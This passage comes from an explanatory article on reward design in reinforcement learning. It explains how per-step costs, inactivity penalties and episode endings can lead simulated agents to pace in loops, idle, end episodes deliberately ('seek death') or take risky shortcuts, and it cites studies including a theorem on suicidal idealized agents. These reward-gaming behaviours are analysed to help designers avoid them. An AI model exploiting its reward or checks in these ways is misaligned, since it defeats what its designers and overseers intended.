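The penalty per metre is higher for a walker that made slow progress. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 m/s for v̄, the average speed towards the goal, which caps the penalty at 22.4 per metre. Without a minimum, a walker that had barely moved would incur an enormous penalty, and one that had moved away from its goal would have a negative speed and receive a reward.

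They tested both versions in five scenarios, with eight training runs each. The walkers also received rewards for approaching and reaching their goals, and first trained with a simpler reward. The scores below are energy use plus the average-speed penalty, regardless of which penalty the walkers trained with. Lower scores are better.

| Penalty during training | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Car | Choke |
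|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 114.8 |
| Optimal speed | 59.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 103.8 | 94.5 |
| Average speed | 58.2 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 111.0 | 95.0 |

The penalties helped noticeably only in Choke, where the crowd has to pass through a narrow opening. In Corridor and Car, the walkers did better without them, even though the score includes one of the two penalties. The reward for approaching the goal probably already kept most walkers moving.

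The non-finishing penalty mattered more when Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed the approach reward in the Circle scenario. Without the penalty, walkers that had already learned to reach their goals soon went back to standing still for the whole episode, even when arriving still earned a reward. Some kept reaching their goals with the average-speed penalty, while those trained with the optimal-speed penalty approached slowly and incurred the mild penalty at the end.

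Discounting helps explain the difference. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away is discounted to 13% of its size. This reduces the optimal-speed penalty from 3.35 to 0.45 per metre, but the average-speed penalty for a nearly motionless walker is still about 3. With γ = 1, walkers trained on energy alone kept their performance without any penalty.

With discounting, a penalty for not finishing can discourage the attempts it is meant to encourage. Consider the robot that crosses the room 70% of the time and otherwise hits a chair at about step 20. If a collision also incurs the non-finishing penalty F, then at γ = 0.99 an attempt returns −2.7 − 0.25F on average, while idling returns −0.135F. No value of F makes the attempt better, and raising F widens the gap, because a penalty at step 20 is discounted much less than the idle robot's penalty at step 200. If only a timeout incurs F, the attempt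 becomes better once F exceeds about 20. *Robot in a China Shop* (2021) uses a reward of this form, with penalties for each step and each collision, and a large penalty only for exceeding the time limit.

### Moving without getting anywhere

An agent can avoid an inactivity penalty by doing the minimum that counts as activity, which need not be useful. On a grid, that may mean stepping back and forth between two squares. To combat this, Sartoretti and colleagues barred robots during training from returning to the square they had just left. Liu and colleagues penalise the same move by 0.3. With the 0.1 penalty for moving, the total for pacing is 0.4 per step, which is still less than the 0.5 for waiting. Their robots can also move diagonally, so a loop of three squares avoids the extra penalty and incurs 0.1 per step, apart from a penalty for straying from the planned route.

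A longer window catches small loops but not large ones. The swimmer whose position is compared with its average position could swim in a circle with a radius above 0.5 and never be penalized. *PokeRL* checks the last 20 actions for repeated patterns, such as alternating between two buttons, and gives a small bonus for breaking out of one. If that bonus exceeded the penalty for the pattern, the agent could increase its total reward by repeatedly starting and leaving loops.

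In a master's project, *A Reinforcement Learning Framework to Minimize Reward Latency in Quantitative Trading*, Nawaz (2025) penalized trading agents for holding more than three times in a row. An agent can avoid the penalty by making any trade on every fourth step. Raising the penalty from 0 to 5 increased the simplest agent's number of actions from 900 to 3,600 after 10,000 training episodes. The effect on profit is unclear, because Nawaz's table lists that agent's highest profit at a penalty of 5, but the discussion of the plots describes losses at the same setting. Nawaz warns that too large a penalty leads agents to trade more and more instead of learning a good strategy.

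The trading library TensorTrade includes an option that rewards activity directly. According to TensorTrade's *Reward Scheme*, the "simple profit" option gives −1 for not holding a trade, 1 for holding one, 2 for buying, and the profit or loss on a sale. An agent that buys once and never sells therefore receives 1 on every later step regardless of the price, even though it is idle again and now has money at risk.

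### When waiting is the right choice

A car waiting at a red light fails almost any inactivity test based on speed or position. Designers of driving agents have handled this by choosing roads without lights, exempting certain stops, or applying the test only after a crash. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car on a simulated highway loses 100 points and the episode ends if its speed is below 0.02 m/s after the first 10 seconds. The penalty for a collision is also 100 points, so a car stopped by traffic loses as much as one that crashes.

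*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) ends the episode with a reward of −1 only when the car is stuck "for no reason", meaning neither behind an obstacle nor stopped at a red light. The simulator tracks the state of every light, so it can apply this exemption reliably. A designer training a car on real roads would have to detect obstacles and red lights, and each error would either penalize a correct stop or excuse a needless one.

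Rewarding an agent for waiting correctly also gives it an incentive to idle. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied an older driving reward that a car receives for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to stay still through the green phase so they could collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down when approaching green lights. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with one based mainly on completing the route, so cars get no reward for waiting.

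*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ends an episode for inactivity only if the car remains in the same collision and moves no more than 1 metre in 100 steps. The learning algorithm then estimates the rewards that would have followed had the episode continued, so ending it early neither penalises the car nor lets it avoid later penalties.

Waiting is also correct when others need to pass. In the crowd study's Car scenario, a moving obstacle blocks the way, and walkers trained from the start with the energy-based reward waited for it or passed behind it. They scored 85 on average, the best result for any reward in that scenario. Walkers trained first with the simpler reward learned to rush in front of the obstacle, and still behaved worse after the reward changed. Sartoretti and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their robots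 could rest on their goals without penalty and did not move aside for others. To remedy this, they gave a penalty of 2 to any resting robot that lengthened another's route by more than ten steps.

In trading, it is especially hard to tell when an agent is right to wait. When every trade has a cost, the best policy ignores weak signals, so a long run of inaction may be correct. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained 50 trading policies in a simulated market and compared them with a near-optimal reference policy. With the noisiest observations, 49 of the 50 appeared too inactive. But the reference could use past observations as well as the current one, and when they allowed for this, the number fell to 38.

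They then checked whether making a single trade recommended by the adjusted reference, then returning to the original policy, would have helped. For 99.3% of the supposed missed gain, it would not have. Yet using the adjusted reference's rule at every step improved all 50 policies. This suggests that penalising individual idle steps may push an agent towards trades that help only if the rest of its behaviour changes too.

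In a second test on Bitcoin prices, Zeng and colleagues made an inactive policy trade when buying or selling pressure was strong, then held the new position for an hour. The average daily result for 2025 improved by 1.35 percentage points. Trading costs fell by 1.39 points and earnings before costs fell by 0.04, so the improvement came from trading less.

Some trading agents get stuck doing nothing. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) found that never trading appeared optimal under a family of rewards that did not adjust for trading volume, because it guaranteed no losses. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) traced inactive policies to a large term in the reward that the agent's trades could not affect. Subtracting what the agent would have earned without trading removed that term, so the fix did not require a penalty for inaction.

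Designers who want to penalise holding can use historical data to build a better test. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards a decision to hold if the price then stays within a neutral band, and penalises it if the price moves further. The test uses information the agent did not have at the time, so it can still penalise a sensible decision after an unexpected price movement. Over many examples, though, it distinguishes quiet markets from missed opportunities, which a count of consecutive holds cannot do.

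### Compared with a cost on every step

In the room with the chairs, pacing along the wall separates the three charges. The table gives undiscounted returns over 200 steps.

| Charge | Standing still | Pacing | Attempt with 70% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step cost, c = 0.1 | −20 | −20 | −5.4 |
| Inactivity penalty, k = 0.1 after ten still steps | −19.1 | 0 | −2 |
| Non-finishing penalty, F = 20 | −20 | −20 | −8 |

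Under the inactivity penalty, pacing is the best of the three options. The robot no longer stays parked, but it has no more reason than before to risk the crossing, and a larger k would not change that. An inactivity penalty also doesn't help with search as a per-step cost does, because the robot still rates fruitless movement as highly as actions it hasn't tried.

The targeted penalties don't punish a careful robot for being slow. A crossing that takes 80 steps instead of 40 still returns 10 under either of them, whereas the per-step cost reduces its return from 6 to 2. An inactivity penalty can also exempt a robot that has stopped for a good reason, if the designer can define and detect such reasons. An inactivity penalty therefore suits tasks where the agent already has a reason to reach the goal and only needs to break a bad habit, as in the inspection study.

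## Why an agent may seek death to stop the penalty

When the robot in the example room hits a chair, its episode ends and it incurs no more costs. The designer set a penalty of 30 for the collision but no reward for the time after it, so that time counts as zero. If every remaining step would bring a negative reward, the robot avoids those losses by ending the episode, and only the collision penalty discourages it from doing so.

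### What an ending is worth

A standard way to model the end of an episode is to have the agent enter an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and where every reward is zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that many algorithms assign this zero implicitly. After the last step of an episode, for example, Q-learning has no next state's value to add to the reward, so it uses the reward alone.

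Suppose the door is locked, c is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. Avoiding the chairs forever then has a discounted value of −10, while the absorbing state has a value of 0. If hitting a chair carried no penalty, the best policy would be to drive into the nearest one, however small the per-step cost. If the collision carries a penalty D, the best policy depends on the sizes of c and D.

When rewards are positive, giving the agent zero reward after an episode ends discourages failure. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements and ends the episode when a character falls, so the character loses the rewards it could have earned by staying up. Ending the episode also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. But if a designer added a per-step cost larger than the reward a character earns early in training, when it imitates poorly, falling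 would save the character from further losses, and the rule would encourage it to fall.

### A constant that matters only when episodes can end

In a task that never ends, subtracting c from every reward changes the return G of each policy by the same amount:

$$G' = G - (c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots) = G - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The ranking of policies stays the same, so the best policy does too. If the episode ends on step N, the agent incurs the cost only N times:

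$$G' = G - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} = G - \frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^N\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term depends on N. It works like a bonus of c/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, discounted by the time the agent takes to get there. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 10 for any ending, whether the agent reaches the door or hits a chair. Discounted to the start of the episode, it is worth 6.7 for reaching the door on step 40 and 9.5 for hitting a chair on step 5. The goal reward and the failure penalty still distinguish the two outcomes, but the per-step cost adds a larger discounted bonus for whichever comes sooner.

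Potential-based shaping gives the same result and shows what would make the cost neutral. In this method, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the established guarantee that the best policies stay the same if the potentials don't change over time. Now give every state the same potential, c/(1 − γ). The added reward is

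$$\gamma\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = -c$$

A per-step cost is shaping with a constant potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make this connection in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that a constant shift can still change the best policy when episodes end, because shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if terminal states have a potential of zero.

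The reason for this condition appears when the shaping rewards are added up over an episode. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the total for an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after n steps in state sₙ, using a result by Marek Grześ:

$$G' = G + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Every policy starts in the same state, so Φ(s₀) does not affect the ranking, but γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on how the episode ends. If the final state has a potential of c/(1 − γ), this term equals the hidden bonus for ending. Setting that potential to zero removes the bonus by raising the penalty on the last transition from c to c/(1 − γ).

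A neutral version would therefore give the agent, when it finishes, the penalties for all the steps it will no longer take. In the room, this final penalty would be 10, equal to the reward for reaching the door. The table compares discounted returns from the starting wall, with no time limit.

| Cost | Door on step 40 | Chair on step 5 | Idling forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.76 | −28.82 | 0 |
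| 0.1 on every step | 3.45 | −29.31 | −10 |
| 0.1 on every step, but 10 on the last | −3.24 | −38.82 | −10 |

A penalty of 10 on the last step lowers every return by exactly 10 compared with no cost at all, so it gives the robot no new reason to crash or to reach the door. The ordinary per-step cost increases the door's lead over idling from 6.76 to 13.45 and shrinks the chair's disadvantage from 28.82 to 19.31. Both changes occur because the cost stops when the episode ends. Removing that exemption for every ending would therefore also remove the added incentive to finish.

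The robot would still explore under the neutral version as it does under an ordinary per-step cost, because its starting values would be just as optimistic.

The hidden bonus also explains why Koenig's action penalty and goal reward are guaranteed to rank policies identically only when episodes can end solely at the goal. If an episode can end another way, the action penalty also rewards that ending.

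### Death as the worst outcome and as the best

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a similar result for AIXI, an idealized, mathematically defined agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying on that step.

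Such an agent treats death as having zero reward, even though nobody chose that value. A policy's value is the sum of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities, and the missing probability adds nothing to that sum. Martin and colleagues prove that each policy's value stays the same in a second environment, where the missing probability leads to a permanent death state with zero reward.

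Two of their theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. An action that causes certain, immediate death has a value of zero. If no reward is negative, the action with a nonzero value must have a positive value, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that does not lead to certain death has a negative value, so the agent chooses death whenever it can.

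Designers could therefore reverse the agent's behaviour by shifting its rewards. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the designer subtracts 1 from each, so they range from −1 to 0. This would not change the ranking of policies in a standard model that never ends. Here, the reward for death stays at 0 while all the others fall, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. An agent that earned 0.9 per step now loses 0.1 per step and does better by dying. Only earning the maximum reward, now 0, on every step would be as good.

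The ranking reverses only because the shift leaves out death. If the designer adds an explicit death state and lowers its reward from 0 to −1 along with the rest, the original ranking returns. This is equivalent to the neutral final charge, because a penalty of c on every step after death adds up to a discounted total of c/(1 − γ).

The theorems are more extreme than most practical cases because they include no separate penalty for dying. A robot with a penalty of 30 for a collision, for example, may still avoid chairs even when every other reward is negative. Martin and colleagues also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from their idealized ones. But the reversal assumes that nothing after the end counts, which is standard in episodic training.

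Ordinary agents differ more from AIXI in how they learn about death. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each danger it survives is evidence that its environment is safe. Its estimated chance of dying on the path it takes falls towards zero, even if the true danger remains. It may still expect to die from something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. In episodic training, by contrast, the program restarts an ordinary agent after each death and records the return. After thousands of deaths, the agent has plenty of evidence that dying stops the penalty.

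Martin and colleagues suggest that death-seeking might serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, rather than keep improving itself. They call the proposal tentative and warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, so designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct. The agent would also have little reason to finish useful work if it had a quicker way to die.

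### Imitators that stop early or never finish

Some of the clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward that a designer wrote. In a method called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, a second network estimates the probability x that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with x, so it learns to behave like the expert. Researchers commonly use one of two formulas:

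$$r = -\log(1-x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \log x$$

Both −log(1 − x) and log x increase as the agent becomes more like the expert, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. Since the end of the episode counts as zero, the positive formula acts partly as an alive bonus and the negative formula partly as a per-step cost. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

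Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states in a row. The expert walks from the start to the middle and then to the goal. An imitator could walk to the middle, return to the start, and then go to the goal. The backward step earns nothing because the expert never takes it, but the imitator can then repeat the first forward step and collect its reward again. With γ = 0.99 and the network's ideal estimates for this case, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44.

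Jena and colleagues show how strong the incentive can become. Suppose the agent receives R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, it can finish and receive R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever, never quite finishing. The loop is worth

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 50R. The loop is better than finishing for any γ above 0.618, and designers rarely use a γ that low.

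To isolate the effect of the sign, both teams also ran the method without training the second network. The untrained network gave every step a probability of 0.5, so the reward was a constant +0.69 or −0.69 and contained no information about the expert. With the positive constant, the simulated one-legged hopper in Kostrikov and colleagues' test scored around 1,000. This was about a third of the expert's score, but better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly. Much of GAIL's apparent skill on this task may therefore come from the incentive to stay upright.

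The negative constant is a per-step cost of 0.69 with no other reward. Jena and colleagues tested it on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early, and DoorKey also requires the agent to find a key and unlock a door. The other three tasks include a way to fail:

- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
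- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
- In DistShift, the agent should cross a room to a goal, and touching lava ends the episode.

The success rates below come from three training runs per reward, with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
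| Positive constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, trained on the expert | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Negative, trained on the expert | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |

In Empty, the agent solved the task every time with only the constant cost and no information from the expert. In RedBlueDoors, it never solved the task. Opening the blue door immediately ends the episode sooner than visiting the red door first, so the best policy under a constant cost fails the task. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues describe the agent as going to the nearest door, which would be red a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 25% in their text and 38% in their table, both far below the rate with training on the expert.

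Not every failure in the table is death-seeking. DoorKey has no failing exit, so its 25% reflects the difficulty of finding the key and the goal. In DistShift, the success rate alone does not show how many failures ended in lava.

Training on the expert considerably reduces termination bias but does not remove it. In GoToDoor, agents with the negative formula had shorter episodes and succeeded slightly less often than agents whose reward could be positive or negative. This would happen if some agents still opened the wrong door to finish sooner.

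An agent may still seek death when its reward can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a related method whose reward is log x − log(1 − x). Early in training, the second network easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly end the episode early instead of learning to imitate. To prevent this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the terminal state. A hand-written reward with many penalties could likewise lead a beginner to end episodes early, even if a skilled agent would earn a positive total.

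*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into a pair of tests for imitation algorithms. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The expert keeps going in the first test, where every step gives a reward of +1, and ends the episode immediately in the second, where every step gives −1. The +1 test detects algorithms that always stop early, which would look perfect on the −1 test alone.

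Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tests, with 15 runs each. Two implementations matched the expert when steps gave +1 and did worse than random behaviour when steps gave −1. The third succeeded at −1 and failed at +1. Which test each one passed depended on whether its reward was biased positive or negative. A high score on a task with variable episode length can therefore come from a bias that happens to suit the task rather than from successful imitation.

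### Time limits that look like deaths

A time limit also ends an episode, and a learning program may treat it like any other ending. Under a per-step cost, this can make running out of time look like success. Suppose the robot receives −1 on every step, including the one that takes it through the door. The program sets the learning target for that last step to −1, because no rewards follow it. If the program treats a timeout as an ending, it sets the same target for the last step of a robot that ran out of time in a corner, so these two steps alone don't teach it to prefer the door.

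Pardo and colleagues argue that how to treat a time limit depends on why it exists. If the deadline is part of the task, nothing after it counts, and the agent should be able to observe how much time remains. If the limit only serves to restart the agent during training, the program should add the estimated value of the state where time ran out, as if the episode had continued. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

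The difference affects how costly idling appears. A robot parked at the wall for 200 steps times out on one of them. If the program treats the timeout as an ending, the value v of idling settles where

$$v = -0.1 + 0.99 \times \frac{199}{200}\,v$$

which gives about −6.7. With bootstrapping, the value is −10, the true discounted cost of idling forever. Treating the limit as a death therefore hides a third of the cost from the learner.

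In one of Müller and Kudenko's experiments, agents had to cross a grid in at most 250 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, so the hidden bonus for ending an episode was 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The agents also received shaping rewards for approaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko shifted the potentials to cancel the −1 on ordinary steps, which turned the hidden bonus into a visible reward of about 20 on the final step, even when the episode ended in a timeout. In some runs the agent learned the route very quickly, but in others it got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

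Müller and Kudenko say longer episodes would probably have helped by giving the agents more chances to find the real goal. They did not see the problem in two tests with neural networks, so it may be less common outside small tabular problems. The stuck agents were responding correctly to what they had recorded, since ending an episode in that square had once earned them a large reward.

Such a record can persist in stored experience. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a grid with −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, replaying past steps from a memory during learning. When timeouts counted as endings, larger memories made learning much worse. With bootstrapping, agents learned faster and the size of the memory hardly mattered. They explain that timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so the old ones become misleading. Under a per-step cost, each old timeout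 also makes an ordinary square look like a good place to end when it isn't.

On a small grid with two goals and a three-step limit, an agent with bootstrapping learned to head for the goal worth 50 even from squares where it could not arrive in time. This policy is best if the agent will have unlimited time after training, but it would be poor if the three-step limit were part of the task itself.

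When a task has a real deadline, it can be correct to fail just before the end. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but each later step in the trap loses 1. The best policy is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the agent loses any points. An agent can learn this if it observes the remaining time; otherwise, it does best by never jumping.

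The one-legged hopper learned a similar strategy. With 300-step episodes and a visible clock, it hopped forward efficiently and then dived at the end to gain extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a fall after step 300 did not reduce its reward. When Pardo and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, with training episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

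Software now makes it easier to treat time limits differently from terminations. Pardo and colleagues had to remove a component of Gym, a standard collection of test environments, that turned time limits into terminations by default. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, reports separately whether an episode reached a terminal state or was cut short. The learning program must still use that information, and designers of custom environments must supply it correctly.

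### The wolf that ran into a rock

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese article that spread widely in 2021, describes a simulated game in which wolves chase sheep. A wolf gains 10 points for catching a sheep, loses 1 for running into a rock, and loses 0.1 for each second without a catch. After many rounds of training, the wolf learned to end its life by running into a rock. The story is an anecdote, but the rewards it describes make the behaviour plausible.

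A wolf that hits a rock after one second ends with −1.1 points. If it chases sheep for 20 seconds and catches nothing, it ends with −2, so a wolf that never succeeds does better by hitting the rock. But even if every chase takes the full 20 seconds, hunting scores higher on average once the wolf catches a sheep more than about 9% of the time. A skilled wolf would probably do that easily.

The wolf may therefore have been stuck in a local optimum, like the idle robots that had met only losses early in training. But if even a well-trained wolf would catch a sheep less than 9% of the time, the rock was the best choice.

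In Jena and colleagues' RedBlueDoors task, opening the blue door straight away is clearly the best policy under the constant cost. An agent that trained for longer would only reach that door faster.

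## How a price on time leads to haste and risk

A per-step cost can cause collisions even when the robot would gain nothing by hitting a chair on purpose. Suppose the robot can cross the room by a slow route that stays well clear of the chairs or a fast one that runs between them and causes more collisions. Each step saved adds c to the return, so if c is high enough, the fast route scores better despite the extra collisions.

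### How much risk a saved step is worth

A route that takes n steps and succeeds with probability p has an expected return, without discounting, of

$$pG - (1-p)D - cn$$

Say the fast route takes Δn fewer steps and fails with additional probability Δp. Each extra failure forfeits the goal reward and incurs the failure penalty, so the fast route loses (G + D)Δp and gains cΔn. It has the higher return exactly when

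$$\Delta p < \frac{c\,\Delta n}{G + D}$$

With G = 1 and D = 100, a collision matters far more than an arrival. The careful route takes 40 steps and succeeds 98% of the time, while the fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. At c = 0.1, the careful route returns −5.02 and the fast one −10.1. At c = 0.3, they return −13.02 and −12.1. The fast route becomes better when c exceeds 0.08 × 101/30, or about 0.269. Above that cost, a robot following the best policy hits a chair once in 10 crossings instead of once in 50. A cost of only about 0.0064 is enough to make the careful route better than idling for 200 steps.

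With only two routes, the collision rate jumps at a single value of c, but a real robot can usually choose among many speeds and clearances. Under its best policy, it speeds up until saving one more step would add more than c/(G + D) to the chance of failure, so even a modest increase in c tends to add some risk.

The same formula implies that one failure counts as much as (G + D)/c steps of delay, which is 375 steps at c = 0.269. If the robot takes ten steps per second, one collision counts as much as 37.5 seconds of delay, a figure that a designer can judge more easily than 0.269. If the designer doubles the control rate to twenty steps per second without changing c, each second carries twice the penalty, and a collision counts as much as only about 19 seconds of delay.

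The formula assumes that failed crossings take as long as successful ones. If collisions happen halfway along each route instead, the robot switches to the fast route at c = 0.268, which is hardly different. But if a failed robot gets stuck under a chair and keeps incurring the cost until step 200, the fast route saves only 14.2 steps on average instead of 30, because it fails more often and each failure is long. The robot then switches only once c exceeds 0.569.

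### Traps that the robot cannot leave

Without a time limit, the wedged robot would incur the per-step cost forever. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study such traps, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Their examples are steep slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones, in tasks where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. They show that if any policy is certain to reach the goal, the best policy under an undiscounted action penalty is also certain to reach it. With discounting, neither the action penalty nor the goal reward guarantees this.

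Without discounting, a route with any chance of never reaching the goal has an infinite expected cost, while a route that is sure to reach it has a finite one. However high the per-step cost c is, risking a trap is therefore never worthwhile, provided that falling into the trap doesn't end the episode and stop the cost.

Discounting caps the cost of being trapped forever, at 20c for γ = 0.95. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a certain route of 60 steps or by a two-step shortcut that has a 50% chance of trapping it permanently. The certain route costs

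$$c\,\frac{1 - 0.95^{60}}{1 - 0.95} \approx 19.1c$$

The shortcut costs 1.95c if it works and 20c if it traps the agent, for an average of about 11.0c. The best discounted policy takes the shortcut, even though the agent then fails to arrive half the time. Discounting shrinks the cost of later steps so much that the long route costs nearly as much as being trapped.

If the shortcut works with probability q, it has the lower discounted cost whenever q is greater than γ^58, where 58 is the number of steps saved. This threshold does not depend on the cost c, which cancels out.

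| Discount factor | Success rate above which the shortcut is better |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 55.8% |
| 0.999 | 94.4% |

Raising γ makes the robot more cautious, but at any value below 1 it will still accept a small enough risk of a permanent trap. A time limit can also make the robot accept such a risk, even without discounting. If every episode stops after 100 steps, the trap costs 100c and the shortcut averages 51c, which is less than the 60c for the certain route. The certain route is better only if the limit is above 118 steps.

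Koenig and Liu interpret discounting as a form of optimism about uncertain outcomes. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which converts an amount of wealth into how good it is to have. If the function is convex (curves upward), a gamble is better than a certain outcome with the same average. A discounted goal reward makes arriving after n steps worth γⁿ, apart from a constant factor. If each step counts as a loss of one unit of wealth, this is a convex exponential function of wealth.

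The optimism appears even without traps. A route that always takes 30 steps has the same average length as one that takes either 10 or 50 with equal probability. At γ = 0.95, however, the fixed route is worth 0.215 and the variable one 0.338, about as much as a route that always takes 21 steps. The variable route is worth more because arriving 20 steps early adds much more value than arriving 20 steps late removes.

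Risk-seeking is usually the wrong attitude for a robot that might fall down a staircase. Koenig, Muise and Sanner observe in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that people tend to be risk-averse in single decisions with high stakes, such as whether to try the million-dollar question on a quiz show. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning tasks.) The paper adds that planning for spacecraft or oil spills often involves such decisions, and that researchers often discount costs purely for mathematical convenience. A designer may therefore make an agent risk-seeking without having considered risk.

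The same cap explains the endless cycling that Georgiev and colleagues proved possible when steps differ in cost. They illustrate it with a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, where an action at position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal at 5 costs 15 in total. Pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite without discounting. With any discount factor below about 0.916, however, pushing against the wall costs less than walking to the goal. Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the agent fails to reach the goal without taking any risk.

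Koenig and Liu developed their analysis further in *The interaction of representations and planning objectives for decision-theoretic planning tasks* (2002). Both papers propose a method called selective state-deletion, which lets ordinary planning programs avoid the problem. But their guarantee covers only tasks where the agent can be certain of reaching the goal. Often every route carries some risk, and the undiscounted penalty can't rank the routes, as in the example of the locked door.

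Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, offer two remedies. The first gives a dead end a finite penalty D, as in the case of a fan who remembers a concert only on the day and can either take a cheap flight with a risky connection or hire a business jet. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight makes sense. The second, for cases such as climbing Everest, treats a dead end as infinitely bad. It first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, then minimizes cost among the policies that achieve that maximum.

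Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. If the finite penalty for failure, D, is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3. The exchange formula gives the same answer, since with no goal reward, a saving of 2 justifies an extra failure probability of 0.5 only if D is below 4. They also prove that every such problem has a threshold for D above which the finite penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one.

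They know of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but say it is usually easy to guess. On 21 test problems, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were best by both standards, and solving the problems this way was at least ten times faster than maximizing the probability of success first. Their model also lets the agent incur the penalty D and give up wherever reaching the goal would cost more. D therefore sets both how much risk the agent takes and how soon it abandons the task, with a low D leading it to give up sooner.

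### What driving rewards prefer

Knox and colleagues examined how published reward functions for driving weigh reaching a destination against crashing. They reviewed 19 papers, chose ten for closer study, and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. They had enough information to calculate returns for nine of the ten. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

For each reward function, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return. The table lists each reward function by its task and shows rounded, undiscounted returns.

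| Task | Terms for time and movement | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | −0.1 per step | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction | −0.01 per step | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | −0.1 per step, reward for speed | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City, with a motion planner | Penalties for driving below the desired speed and for running out of time | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City, with a desired speed | Reward for matching that speed, −1 and an early end for stopping without cause | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
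| City, distance | Reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City, speed | Reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
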